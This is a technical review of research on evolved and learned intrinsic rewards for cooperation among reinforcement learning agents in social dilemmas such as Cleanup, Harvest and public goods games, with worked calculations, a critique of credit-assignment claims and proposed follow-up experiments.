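The agent never receives $F$. It tries to maximise $r$, which can be quite different from $F$ as long as agents that learn from $r$ end up with high fitness.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 20,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps. After that, the agent can eat by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escapes. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, a meal 10,000 steps away is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a meal now.

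Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave an agent that had just eaten 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry agent usually received −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 while a box was half open. Opening boxes therefore reduced the penalty for hunger, and the agent practised it throughout the half of its life before food appeared. It then ate at almost its full rate immediately, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes to get food.

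By comparing the fitness of many lifetimes, the search found a connection to later food that the successful agent could not have learned from its own experience, and stored it as a small immediate reward. Singh and colleagues write that evolved rewards "convert distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior".

A second experiment showed that the size of such rewards matters. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best eating-only one also penalised thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

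*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, stresses that the discount factor is part of the agent and is not used to calculate fitness. It argues that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limits. In a further experiment, an agent had to find worms that it could not see from a distance. When rewarded only for eating, it found about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, fewer than the 61 it found by moving at random. With the best reward function, which mainly rewarded actions the agent had not tried recently, it found 409.

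*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) poses the same problem, defining fitness as total extrinsic reward over a lifetime, but improves the reward function by gradient steps instead of searching through candidates. Both methods select for what works in the environments where they run, so the resulting reward function may fail in others. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) examines this risk by exposing a reward function found by search to an exploit that was absent during the search.

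All these experiments involve one agent at a time. If such an agent could learn for long enough in an unchanging environment, a plain reward for eating would suffice. A social dilemma is harder because an agent that predicted every consequence correctly could still gain by defecting. An evolved reward therefore has to compensate for limited foresight and overcome a conflict of interest. Whether it can overcome that conflict depends on whose success the fitness function measures.

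### Why individual success selects for selfishness

The difficulty is easy to calculate in a public goods game. In the version used in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each player can contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor $r$ and divides the result equally among all $k$ players, where $1 < r < k$.

Suppose, for example, that there are five players, each contribution is 1 point, and the factor is 3. Each contribution then gives every player 0.6 points, including the contributor. The contributor ends up 0.4 points worse off, while the other four gain 2.4 points in total.

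Now suppose that evolution can choose between two reward functions. The selfish one pays an agent its own points. The generous one pays it its own points plus a quarter of everyone else's. An agent with the generous reward function receives $-0.4 + 0.25 \times 2.4 = 0.2$ for contributing, so it learns to contribute. A selfish agent receives −0.4 and learns to keep its point. Fitness counts only the points each agent actually earns:

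| Generous players in the group | Points for each generous player | Points for each selfish player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

In every mixed group, the selfish players finish exactly 1 point ahead of the generous ones. Generous players belong, on average, to groups that earn more, but under random mixing this makes up only part of the difference. If half of a large population is generous, any player meets two generous others on average. A selfish player then earns 1.2 points on average and a generous one $0.6 \times 3 - 1 = 0.8$. The gap of 0.4 is the same for any proportion of generous players.

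Selection on individual points therefore keeps copying the selfish reward function until nobody contributes and everyone earns 0, although each member of a fully generous group would earn 2. Biologists reached a similar conclusion about animals. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that behaviour that harms the individual but benefits the group is unlikely to evolve under many conditions, and that the idea of selection acting only on whole groups lost support from the 1960s.

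Later harm can change the result if enough of it falls on the player who caused it. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game with a prosperous state, where the factor is $r_A$, and a degraded state, where it is a lower $r_B$. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of players who defect, and the game recovers only when everybody cooperates. A lone defector in a group of cooperators saves its cost of 1 but loses its share $r_A/k$ of the return on it. With probability $1/k$, the next round takes place in the degraded state, which costs the defector a further $r_A - r_B$, discounted by $\gamma$. Cooperation is stable for learners who care only about themselves when

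$$1 - \frac{r_A}{k} < \frac{\gamma (r_A - r_B)}{k}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k < r_A + \gamma (r_A - r_B).$$

The result assumes that $\gamma(r_A - r_B)$ is at least 1, so that players also want to restore a degraded environment. With factors of 3 and 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is about 4.49, so the largest group that can sustain cooperation has four players. Removing the discount would raise the limit only to 4.5, so even perfectly patient players could not sustain cooperation in a group of five.

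### When generous agents meet each other

One remedy is to group players with the same reward function more often than chance would. Suppose that each of a player's four partners has the player's own reward function with probability $a$, and is otherwise a random member of the population. On average, a generous player then has $4a$ extra generous partners compared with a selfish player. Each extra partner adds 0.6 points to the player's score, for a total of $2.4a$, while the player's own generosity lowers it by 0.4. Generous players therefore score higher than selfish ones when $a$ is above one sixth. If players meet only others with the same reward function, generous players earn 2 points and selfish players earn nothing.

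This is a case of Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. As *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* states it, a gene for cooperative behaviour spreads if

$$c < b \times r,$$

where $c$ is the reproductive cost to the cooperator, $b$ the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ their relatedness. (This $r$ is neither a reward nor the factor in the public goods game.) Relatedness is the probability that the recipient carries the same copy of the gene by descent. In the public goods example, the cost is 0.4, the benefit to the others is 2.4, and $a$ takes the place of relatedness.

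The mechanism requires that the benefits of cooperation go to other cooperators more often than they would by chance, but the cooperators need not be related. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, named after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one.

Wang and colleagues built a greenbeard system for learning agents, called assortative matchmaking. It ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, cooperativeness is the number of steps the agent spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it depends on how far the agent's return fell below its group's average, on the assumption that a restrained agent eats less.

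The Harvest measure is rough, because an agent also falls below the average if it harvests badly or if others have fined it for overharvesting. The method also needs someone outside the game to observe and rank the agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available in these games.

Where the ranking works, it also helps with delayed harm. A restrained agent in a random group leaves apples that others soon take, so restraint adds little to its own return by the end of the episode. In a group of restrained agents, the patches survive and everyone harvests from them later. Selection can then favour restraint even though it still depends only on individual returns.

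### Rewards calculated from shared genes

Hamilton's rule can also serve directly as a recipe for a reward function. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent $i$ an artificial genotype $g_i$, a list of $n$ whole numbers that stand for genes. The similarity $h(g_i, g_j)$ of two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists agree. Each agent learns from its own reward plus the rewards of all the others, weighted by similarity:

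$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j.$$

In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, this reward makes cooperation the better choice when $c < hb$, which has the form of Hamilton's rule. With genotypes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0], similarity is three quarters, so both agents gain by cooperating whenever the benefit exceeds the cost by more than a third. In the public goods example, an agent would contribute if its similarity to the others was above one sixth, the same threshold as for assortment.

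Rosseau and colleagues tested the formula on two kinds of network. In the first, every agent played every other. There were 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. An agent could recognise each opponent but could not see its genotype, so it had to learn separately how to treat each one. Agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above $c/b$ and to defect against the rest, whereas without the added rewards they all defected. If the benefit is twice the cost, for example, the threshold is one half, and an agent cooperates with the 21 others that share at least four of its six genes.

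In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart and had to use one policy for all of them. Rosseau and colleagues arranged 64 agents in eight communities of eight and gave each community its own genotype. Cooperation increased when agents had fewer links outside their community, because they then played more of their games with genetically identical agents.

Some cooperation also appeared in this second experiment without the added rewards. Geng and colleagues show that agents of this type can settle into frequent cooperation because they explore too little, even though defecting would earn them higher rewards. This effect disappears when the agents explore enough. Rosseau and colleagues reduced exploration as training progressed, so part of the cooperation in their experiment may have the same cause.

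Neither experiment includes delayed harm. Both players receive the full consequences of their choices in the same round, and the discount factor is 0, so agents ignore later rounds. In Harvest, an agent with this discount factor would take the last apple from a patch even if all the other players were its clones, because the loss begins on the next step. With a larger discount factor, the clones would learn from the undivided total of the group's rewards, which brings back the problem that each agent's reward depends mostly on what others did.

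Rosseau and colleagues leave delayed settings to future work, noting that rewards there no longer match a single clear action. One scheme they propose for such settings rewards an agent at every step for each living relative. This signal is frequent, but it would reflect the depletion of a food supply only after relatives had begun to starve. The experiments also involve no evolution, since the genotypes stay fixed and the researchers derived the reward formula from theory.

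### Copying what works

Wang and colleagues' other remedy was to keep random mixing but give every member of a group the same reward function. An agent with a selfish reward function then has no generous groupmates to exploit. In the public goods example, a group with the generous function earns 10 points and a group with the selfish one earns 0, so selection on group totals favours the generous function.

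Biologists call this group selection. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes it as competition on two levels, among individuals within groups and among groups. Group selection is closely connected to assortment. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* analyses a model with both levels of competition and finds that, when fitness depends linearly on behaviour, the condition for altruism to spread is Hamilton's rule. When all five players share a reward function, their relatedness is in effect 1.

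Wang and colleagues carried out the selection with population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) developed in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to tune a learning algorithm's settings. The method trains many networks at the same time with different settings and periodically measures each network's performance. It replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly at random, and continues training.

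The measure that decides which network gets copied can differ from the objective the networks train on, though Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated. In their example, the goal is to minimize two quantities, and each training setting reduces only one of them. Neither setting is sufficient alone, but a network that switches between them can reduce both, and its progress can be measured against the true goal. The measure also needs no gradient, so it can be a count of apples at the end of an episode.

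Wang and colleagues treated the numbers in a reward function as more settings of this kind. Gradient learning changes an agent's behaviour to earn more reward under its current reward function, while selection gradually changes the function itself.

### One episode of shared reward network evolution

The algorithm maintains a population of 50 policy networks, which choose actions, and a separate population of reward networks, which turn information about everyone's extrinsic rewards into an intrinsic reward. For each episode, it draws five policies at random and gives them all the same reward network. It runs 500 of these episodes in parallel, each lasting 1,000 steps.

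At every step, each player produces one number, called its feature. Wang and colleagues tried two versions. In the retrospective version, the feature is a fading total of the player's extrinsic rewards,

$$e_j^t = 0.975\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

which is the same kind of trace that Hughes and colleagues used for guilt and envy. In the prospective version, the feature is the player's own estimate of the discounted extrinsic reward it will receive from now on.

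The reward network receives all five features, with those of the player it is rewarding placed first. If $\mathbf{f}_i$ is this list for player $i$, the intrinsic reward is

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top} \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}^{\top} \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\right).$$

The network has two hidden units. Each computes a weighted sum of the five features, using its own weights from $\mathbf{W}$, and adds a constant from $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ leaves a positive result unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ determine how much each unit adds to the reward or subtracts from it. The reward function therefore has only 14 parameters: ten in $\mathbf{W}$, two in $\mathbf{b}$ and two in $\mathbf{v}$.

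This network can express something close to guilt. One hidden unit can subtract the average of the other players' traces from the player's own, so that its output is positive only when the player is ahead of that average. A negative entry in $\mathbf{v}$ then turns the output into a penalty. This only approximates the Fehr-Schmidt formula. In the earlier example of a player with 10 points among others with 12, 12, 4 and 4, the formula gives an average lead of 3, whereas the hidden unit subtracts the others' average of 8 and gives a lead of 2. The same network can also express a reward for other players' success, or a mixture of motives that economists have not named.

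The reward network's inputs contain no information about apples or waste, so it can't directly penalise taking the last apple in a patch. Prospective features could indicate that a patch is bare, but only if the players have already learned to lower their estimates when they see a bare patch. Retrospective features contain no forecast, so any useful penalty based on them has to rely on a connection between who has eaten recently and what later happens to the apple stock.

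Each policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from its total reward, which is the extrinsic reward plus $u_i$. The discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm trains on segments of at most 100 steps. The policy network has a memory and receives the agent's latest action, extrinsic reward and intrinsic reward as inputs, so agents can react to the intrinsic reward during an episode as well as learn from it afterwards.

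After the episode, the algorithm updates two kinds of fitness:

- The fitness of a policy depends on the extrinsic reward that this player earned.
- The fitness of the reward network depends on the extrinsic rewards of all five players together.

Both totals include losses from fines but exclude intrinsic reward. Producing large rewards therefore isn't enough to raise a reward network's fitness; the network has to lead groups to earn more points in the game.

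To reduce the effect of luck, the algorithm averages fitness over many episodes. If $R^n$ is the total from the latest episode, the new fitness is

$$F^n = 0.999\, F^{n-1} + 0.001\, R^n.$$

A network takes part in evolution only after a burn-in period of 4 million agent steps. For a policy, that is 4,000 episodes, after which the starting value makes up only about 2% of its average. The algorithm then replaces less successful networks with copies of more successful ones and mutates some of the numbers. Mutations multiply a policy's learning rate, and the setting that controls how much it explores, by 0.8 or 1.2. They raise or lower the numbers in a reward network by 0.1. Copies of policies keep what the original has learned, which Wang and colleagues compare to Lamarck's idea that animals inherit acquired traits.

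The two kinds of selection can favour opposite behaviours. A policy that eats while others clean earns more than they do, so selection among policies favours copying it. Only the reward networks are selected on the group's total reward. If they make free riding unattractive, gradient learning moves policies away from it, and the outcome depends on whether this effect outweighs the selection advantage of the remaining free riders. Wang and colleagues report that in practice the groups learned to cooperate.

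Keeping the two populations apart prevents a reward network from succeeding only because it belongs to a skilful player. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler arrangement, in which each agent has its own reward network and selection copies the agent and its network together according to the agent's return. Under random matching, this arrangement has the same weakness as the public goods example, because an agent whose reward network makes it clean the river scores below the agents that eat the resulting apples.

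### How a late loss changes an immediate reward

The parts of the algorithm work over very different lengths of time. The figures in the last column below are calculated from the published settings. For example, a total that keeps 97.5% of its value per step has an effective memory of $1/(1 - 0.975) = 40$ steps.

| Part of the algorithm | Setting | Effective reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of recent rewards | Decay of 0.975 | About 40 steps back |
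| Reinforcement learning | Discount factor of 0.99 | About 100 steps ahead |
| Return from one episode | No discount | All 1,000 steps, equally |
| Average fitness | Smoothing of 0.001 | About 1,000 episodes |

If an agent's action at step 100 causes an apple to be lost at step 900, the loss hardly affects what the agent learns from its extrinsic reward, but it counts as much in the reward network's fitness as an apple eaten at step 100.

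The earlier example of the stripped site shows the separate effects of discounting and of sharing the loss. In that example, taking one apple ended 500 steps of regrowth that five players would have shared. The next table gives the net effect of taking the apple under the same assumptions, when the lost regrowth is 25 apples, as before, and when it is only 3.

| Lost regrowth | Player's discounted reward | Player's return over the episode | Group's return |
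|---|---|---|---|
| 25 apples | +0.02 | −4 | −24 |
| 3 apples | +0.88 | +0.4 | −2 |

When the group loses 25 apples, removing the discount is enough to make taking the apple a bad choice, so even selection on individual returns could favour a reward function that discourages it. When the group loses 3, the player still gains over the whole episode, so only selection on the group's return would favour such a reward function. The second case has the same numbers as the public goods game, in which a contribution of 1 produces 3 points to be split among five players.

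A long average also makes small effects easier to detect. In the earlier illustration of a map with 100 sites, random regrowth caused the group's total to vary by about 49 apples per episode. If episodes vary independently, averaging with a smoothing factor of 0.001 reduces this variation to about 1.1 apples. A reward network whose groups reliably save 24 apples per episode would then stand out. Real groups also vary for many other reasons, mainly because their policies are still learning, but random matching exposes all the reward networks to the same pool of policies.

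Suppose one reward network penalises players for getting ahead and another has no effect. Groups with the first network eat more slowly at the start, their patches survive, and they have collected more by step 1,000. After many episodes, the first network has the higher average, so the algorithm copies it over the other with small changes. Later players receive the penalty within a step or so of eating, well inside the 100 steps over which they can learn. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to evolution condensing the group's long-term success into rewards on the timescale of individual learning, which they say improves credit assignment between selfish acts and their later harm to the group.

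Selection compares reward functions of 14 numbers each, using a single total per episode. Reinforcement learning connects the act with the penalty, but the connection between the penalty and the later harvest appears only as a statistical difference between the reward networks that survived and those that did not. No part of this process identifies which apple caused the shortage, and an agent can behave well without its own value estimate ever reflecting that a stripped patch stays bare.

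The constant reshuffling complicates this explanation. A policy is usually paired with a different reward network in its next episode, and it keeps what it learned in the last one. If training under one network makes policies more restrained, groups playing under other networks also benefit, so the first network gains little advantage over them. It can gain a more lasting advantage if players behave differently while receiving its rewards, which is possible because the policy takes its latest intrinsic reward as an input. The intrinsic reward would then serve partly as a signal of how the other players are currently doing.

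Wang and colleagues describe their method as closer to evolving a form of communication than to supplying more frequent rewards. They also acknowledge that it departs from the usual model of group selection, because policies keep changing the reward network they are paired with. The policies both learn from the intrinsic reward and receive it as an input. Training them without that input would show how much of the benefit comes from each use of the reward.

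## What the evolved rewards achieved and what they prove

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in Cleanup and Harvest. Groups of five players had no reward network, a separate network for each player, or one network that all five shared. Players met at random or, in some groups without a shared network, through assortative matchmaking. The networks received either each player's past rewards or the rewards that player expected.

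### Returns in each condition

The table shows the group's total extrinsic reward per episode. Where there were reward networks, they received past rewards.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per player | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per player | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
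| Shared by the group | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

The 400 points in Harvest are what a group collects when everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

Grouping cooperators together did not help agents without reward networks, probably because an agent gets better partners only in later episodes, while its learning counts only rewards from the current one. Learning would therefore tend to undo any cleaning or restraint that improved the agent's ranking. Individual reward networks under random matching failed because they tended to evolve selfishly, as the public goods calculation predicts.

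Shared networks also did as well as the hand-set inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the inequity aversion figure comes from their 2018 study, which used a different learning algorithm. The error bands show only how much the agents within a population differ. Those agents learned by playing with one another, so the bands can't show whether a second run of evolution would produce similar results.

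Shared networks that received expected rewards beat the baseline, but they were less stable and earned less than those that received past rewards. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents have to learn good value estimates before expected rewards become useful, whereas past rewards come directly from the game. They also mention, without showing the data, that returns became very high when training could adjust one agent's estimates to suit another agent's learning. They didn't pursue this because it amounts to central training.

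Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found a related problem with hand-set inequity aversion. They added an estimate of future reward to each player's trace, because a player who has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. The estimate helped when agents saw the whole map. With a 15-by-15 window, the size Wang and colleagues used, inequity-averse agents with the estimate collected no apples in Cleanup, while separately tuned agents without it collected 573. The cause may not carry over to the 2019 study, because each player there supplied its own estimate, whereas each agent in the 2026 study applied its own critic to another player's view of the map.

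### Fines, equality and the timing of the harvest

In Harvest, agents without reward networks ate the apples extremely quickly, while agents with them spread their eating over much more of the episode. Groups that shared a network based on past rewards also had very high equality and few fines. Fines were more common with individual networks and with networks based on expected rewards. Networks based on expected rewards also tended to lower equality. Wang and colleagues use the fines to explain the differences in return.

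Cleanup groups fined each other less. Their equality was lower and varied more during training, even when returns were high. Wang and colleagues note that equality isn't necessarily optimal in this game, where a group can do well with some players cleaning while others eat. They don't report sustainability for Cleanup because the measure means little there.

### What the networks came to reward

In the best Cleanup networks, one of the two hidden-unit weights in $\mathbf{v}$ evolved to be close to 0, leaving a single working unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this game may have needed a more complex reward to keep others from overharvesting.

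The weights on the players' traces took arbitrary but positive values in both games. In Cleanup, this rules out guilt, which requires weights of opposite sign on the player's own trace and the others'. With one working unit and only positive weights, the intrinsic reward goes up whenever anyone eats, including the player itself. Evolution in Cleanup produced something closer to a bonus for the group's recent success than to inequity aversion, the outcome Hughes and colleagues had wondered about.

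Such a bonus can be strong even with small weights, because the traces enlarge it as they do guilt. With the published settings, the discounted total from one apple is about 29 times its first contribution. A combined weight of 0.035 would therefore make another player's apple worth as much as the extrinsic reward for one's own.

Hughes and colleagues had dismissed rewarding agents for the group's total, but evolution produced a similar reward, and it worked. Mohamed and colleagues obtained comparable behaviour without evolution by giving each agent its own reward plus a bonus, a fixed multiple of the average of the others' traces. In Cleanup, five such agents collected 1,530 apples, the most of any method in their comparison, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Their result suggests that evolution was useful in Cleanup for finding the bonus, but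 that a designer could have written it directly.

The Harvest networks are harder to interpret. One possibility, which Wang and colleagues did not test, is that the two opposed units reward a moderate pace of eating. Let $S$ be the sum of the five traces, and suppose the intrinsic reward is

$$u = 0.1\max(S, 0) - 0.2\max(S - 40,\, 0).$$

These numbers are only an illustration. With a memory of about 40 steps, $S$ is 40 when the group eats one apple per step and 80 when it eats two. The reward rises to 4 at the slower pace and falls back to 0 at the faster one, so it would discourage a rush for apples while the rush was under way.

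Wang and colleagues attribute the arbitrary weights on the traces to random matching, because a given position in the network's input holds a different partner's trace in each episode. This explains four of the five positions. The first position always holds the player's own trace, so its weight could have evolved to differ from the others, but the paper reports no such pattern.

### Did evolution improve credit assignment?

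Wang and colleagues claim that evolution improves credit assignment by turning the group's long-term success into prompt rewards for each agent. They also suggest that it promotes cooperation by using social signals, such as how selfish an agent currently is.

For its claim about credit assignment, the paper cites the 2018 study, in which late delivery removed the benefit of guilt and envy. None of the paper's own experiments delayed the evolved reward. The 2018 result doesn't establish that a delay would remove the evolved reward's benefit too, because that reward responds to different things than guilt and envy do.

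In Cleanup, the claim doesn't fit the evolved reward well. Cleaning raises the intrinsic reward only after the apples have grown and somebody has eaten them. As long as nobody eats or fines anyone, all five traces stay at zero and the network outputs the same reward whatever else the agents do. The evolved reward therefore gives the cleaner a share of a benefit that would otherwise go to others, but it doesn't make that benefit arrive sooner. In Harvest, a reward like the one illustrated above would come early, so the claim is more plausible there.

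The individual networks partly test the effect of a long time horizon without the group's interest, because evolution selected them by each player's own undiscounted return over the whole episode. They brought no improvement in Cleanup and a moderate one in Harvest. The Harvest gain may have come from evolution making up for discounting, as it could in the earlier example where stripping a site lost the group 25 apples. But these groups also fined each other more, and fines can protect the apples without anyone learning about regrowth. The much larger gains came from sharing a network or grouping cooperators together, both of which make selection favour benefits to others.

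The reward network also changes what agents can observe, because their latest intrinsic reward is one of their inputs. An agent with a network can therefore track how well the others have been doing, even when they are outside its view. In Cleanup, a purely selfish agent at the river could use this reward to judge when to return to the orchard.

This kind of information may help agents work out where their rewards come from. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tested language models in extended versions of the two games, suggests that agents that see only their own apple rewards may credit their harvesting, overlook the team's cleaning and keep free riding. However, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) found that in a small food-sharing game, seeing another agent's internal state was not enough to make agents help it. They helped only when their own internal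 state depended directly on the other's.

Even the effect of sharing a network is hard to isolate, because the experiment made three changes at once. Unlike individual networks, shared networks go to every player in the group, evolve in a separate population from the policies, and are selected on the group's return. In the public goods example, selection on the group's return would be enough by itself to favor generosity, because each generous player adds 2 points to the total whoever its partners are. Giving everyone the same network would also be enough, because the five individual returns then add up to the group's return.

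Hughes and colleagues describe the result more cautiously in their 2025 study, which shares two authors with the 2019 paper. They report that altruistic motivations did not evolve when fitness depended only on individual rewards but could evolve when group members' fitness was linked. They don't mention credit assignment in that summary.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train new agents with a finished reward network in several ways, after stopping its evolution so that it can't adapt to the changed arrangement. The table lists three versions to compare with the original arrangement.

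| Intrinsic reward for learning | Intrinsic reward as an input | What equal cooperation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Removed | The agents don't need the extra information |
| Removed | Prompt | The information is enough without a new objective |
| Late, enlarged to offset discounting | Prompt | Early delivery isn't the reason for the benefit |

The third version tests the claim about timing. Its delay should be well above 40 steps, because the traces already spread each apple's reward over about that long. If cooperation collapsed despite the larger reward, prompt delivery would matter, not just the size of the reward.

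Even that result would show only that agents need a signal soon after they act, not that they have learned what happens to a stripped patch. This is easier to check in Wang and colleagues' agents than in most, because they estimate future extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separately, but the paper doesn't report whether the extrinsic estimate falls when an agent strips a patch.

### Visible rewards and a common network

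The method assumes that every player's reward is visible. Wang and colleagues made this assumption to separate the effects of evolution from those of information quality. They acknowledge that it rarely holds in real systems, and they propose adding noise, partial visibility or even deception to the signal.

Mohamed and colleagues show how agents might manage without seeing each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that prediction to the others' observations and actions. In Cleanup, groups that relied on these estimates produced about as much as groups that saw the true rewards, but in Harvest they produced less than the best groups with true rewards. The approach works best when everyone receives the same reward for the same events, and agents still see each other's observations during training. It also uses hand-set preferences,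 so it doesn't show whether reward networks could evolve from such estimates.

One version in the 2026 study comes closer to assigning credit for harm to others. It changes how strongly learning reinforces each action but leaves each agent's reward unchanged. In Harvest, agents trained this way earned twice the collective return of ordinary agents and ate their apples four times as late on average. Mohamed and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test directly, is that when an agent strips a patch, its critic assigns a lower value to the other players' positions, so the action receives less credit. This works only if the critic has already learned that such positions are poor.

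Another assumption is that a designer can give all players in a group the same reward network. Wang and colleagues compare the network to a cultural norm, whose success depends on how well the groups that follow it do. But a person can ignore a norm while others follow it, and Wang and colleagues never put a player with a selfish reward function into a cooperative group.

In the public goods example, such a player would gain at the others' expense. This can't happen with shared networks, because every network plays only with copies of itself. It can happen with individual networks under random matching, and those are the networks that failed. A direct test would be to remove one player's intrinsic reward from a trained cooperative group and let everyone continue learning. This would show whether the others could limit the free rider, for instance with fines, or would stop cooperating themselves.

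### Later work on evolved rewards

There appears to be no published replication of these experiments as of October 2026. There also appears to be no study from 2024 to 2026 that evolves social rewards in Cleanup or Harvest and tests the claim about credit assignment. Mohamed and colleagues mention the 2019 work but compare their method only with hand-set preferences. Other recent studies evolve or search for something related:

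- *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024) uses public goods games, but evolves how much agents explore and leaves their rewards alone.
- Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulates creatures that pass a reward function to their offspring after revising it in light of their own experience. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the end. Survival takes the place of a fitness score, and there is no selection by a group's return.
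- *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) searches for whole cooperative programs instead of reward functions.

*LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) addresses credit assignment directly, but only in team tasks. A language model writes reward functions that combine individual and team performance, along with functions that add information to what agents observe. After training agents with several candidates, the system gives the best ones back to the language model to improve. In one task, where agents have to spread out to cover a set of landmarks, the share covered rose from 0.24 to 0.747 with one of the three learning algorithms tested.

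They also tested the two kinds of function separately, before any evolution. With the same algorithm, new rewards alone improved coverage by 33.3% and new observations alone by 22.1%. With a second algorithm, the new observations improved coverage by 41.7%, and with a third, the new rewards reduced it. In these tasks, then, the value of new rewards or observations depends on the learning algorithm. However, all the agents have the same goal, so the results don't show how either change would affect an agent that gains by defecting.

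It is also unclear how much evolution itself contributes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* used a single agent to compare an evolutionary search over twelve reward parameters with a random search of the same size. Neither of its two preregistered tests showed an advantage for the evolutionary search. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison for their 14 parameters, so a random search that selected reward networks by group return might have found equally good ones.

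## Agents that learn to pay one another

Evolution adjusts a reward function from outside the agents, over thousands of episodes. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) has the agents adjust one another's rewards instead. In its method, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions while all of them are still learning to play. An agent that picks apples can then reward another for cleaning the river, and the cleaner receives that reward on the step when it cleans.

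A simpler design would add "give a reward" to each agent's list of actions, but Yang and colleagues explain that this works badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, but a reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after it has learned from the reward, usually over many episodes. Within the episode, the giver therefore loses reward and gains nothing in return.

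### Recipients learn, then givers

Each agent $i$ has a policy with parameters $\theta^i$ and a separate network, the incentive function, with parameters $\eta^i$. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and returns a payment for each of those agents between 0 and a fixed maximum. An agent cannot pay itself, and it cannot fine others because payments are never negative.

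If $r^{j,\text{env}}$ is the extrinsic reward of agent $j$, its total reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t^j = r_t^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o_t^i, a_t^{-i}),$$

where $r^j_{\eta^i}$ is the payment from agent $i$, $o_t^i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and $a_t^{-i}$ are the actions of everyone except $i$. Each round of training then has two steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and every recipient $j$ updates its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on this total reward. With learning rate $\beta$, its parameters change from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta f^j$, where $f^j$ is the usual policy gradient.
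2. The agents play another episode with the updated policies, and every giver $i$ changes $\eta^i$ to increase $J^i - \alpha L^i$.

Here $J^i$ is the giver's discounted extrinsic return in the new episode, excluding any payments it received. $L^i$ is the discounted total it paid out in the old episode, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that cost.

The incentive function has no direct effect on $J^i$. It works only through the recipients' updated policies, so its gradient follows from the chain rule:

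$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i.$$

The factor $\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j$ is the effect of a slightly different payment on what recipient $j$ learned. Written out, it is

$$\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\,\left(\nabla_{\eta^i} G_t^j\right)^{\top},$$

where $G_t^j$ is the recipient's return from step $t$ onward, payments included. A higher payment raises the return that the recipient's algorithm credits to the action, which makes the action more likely.

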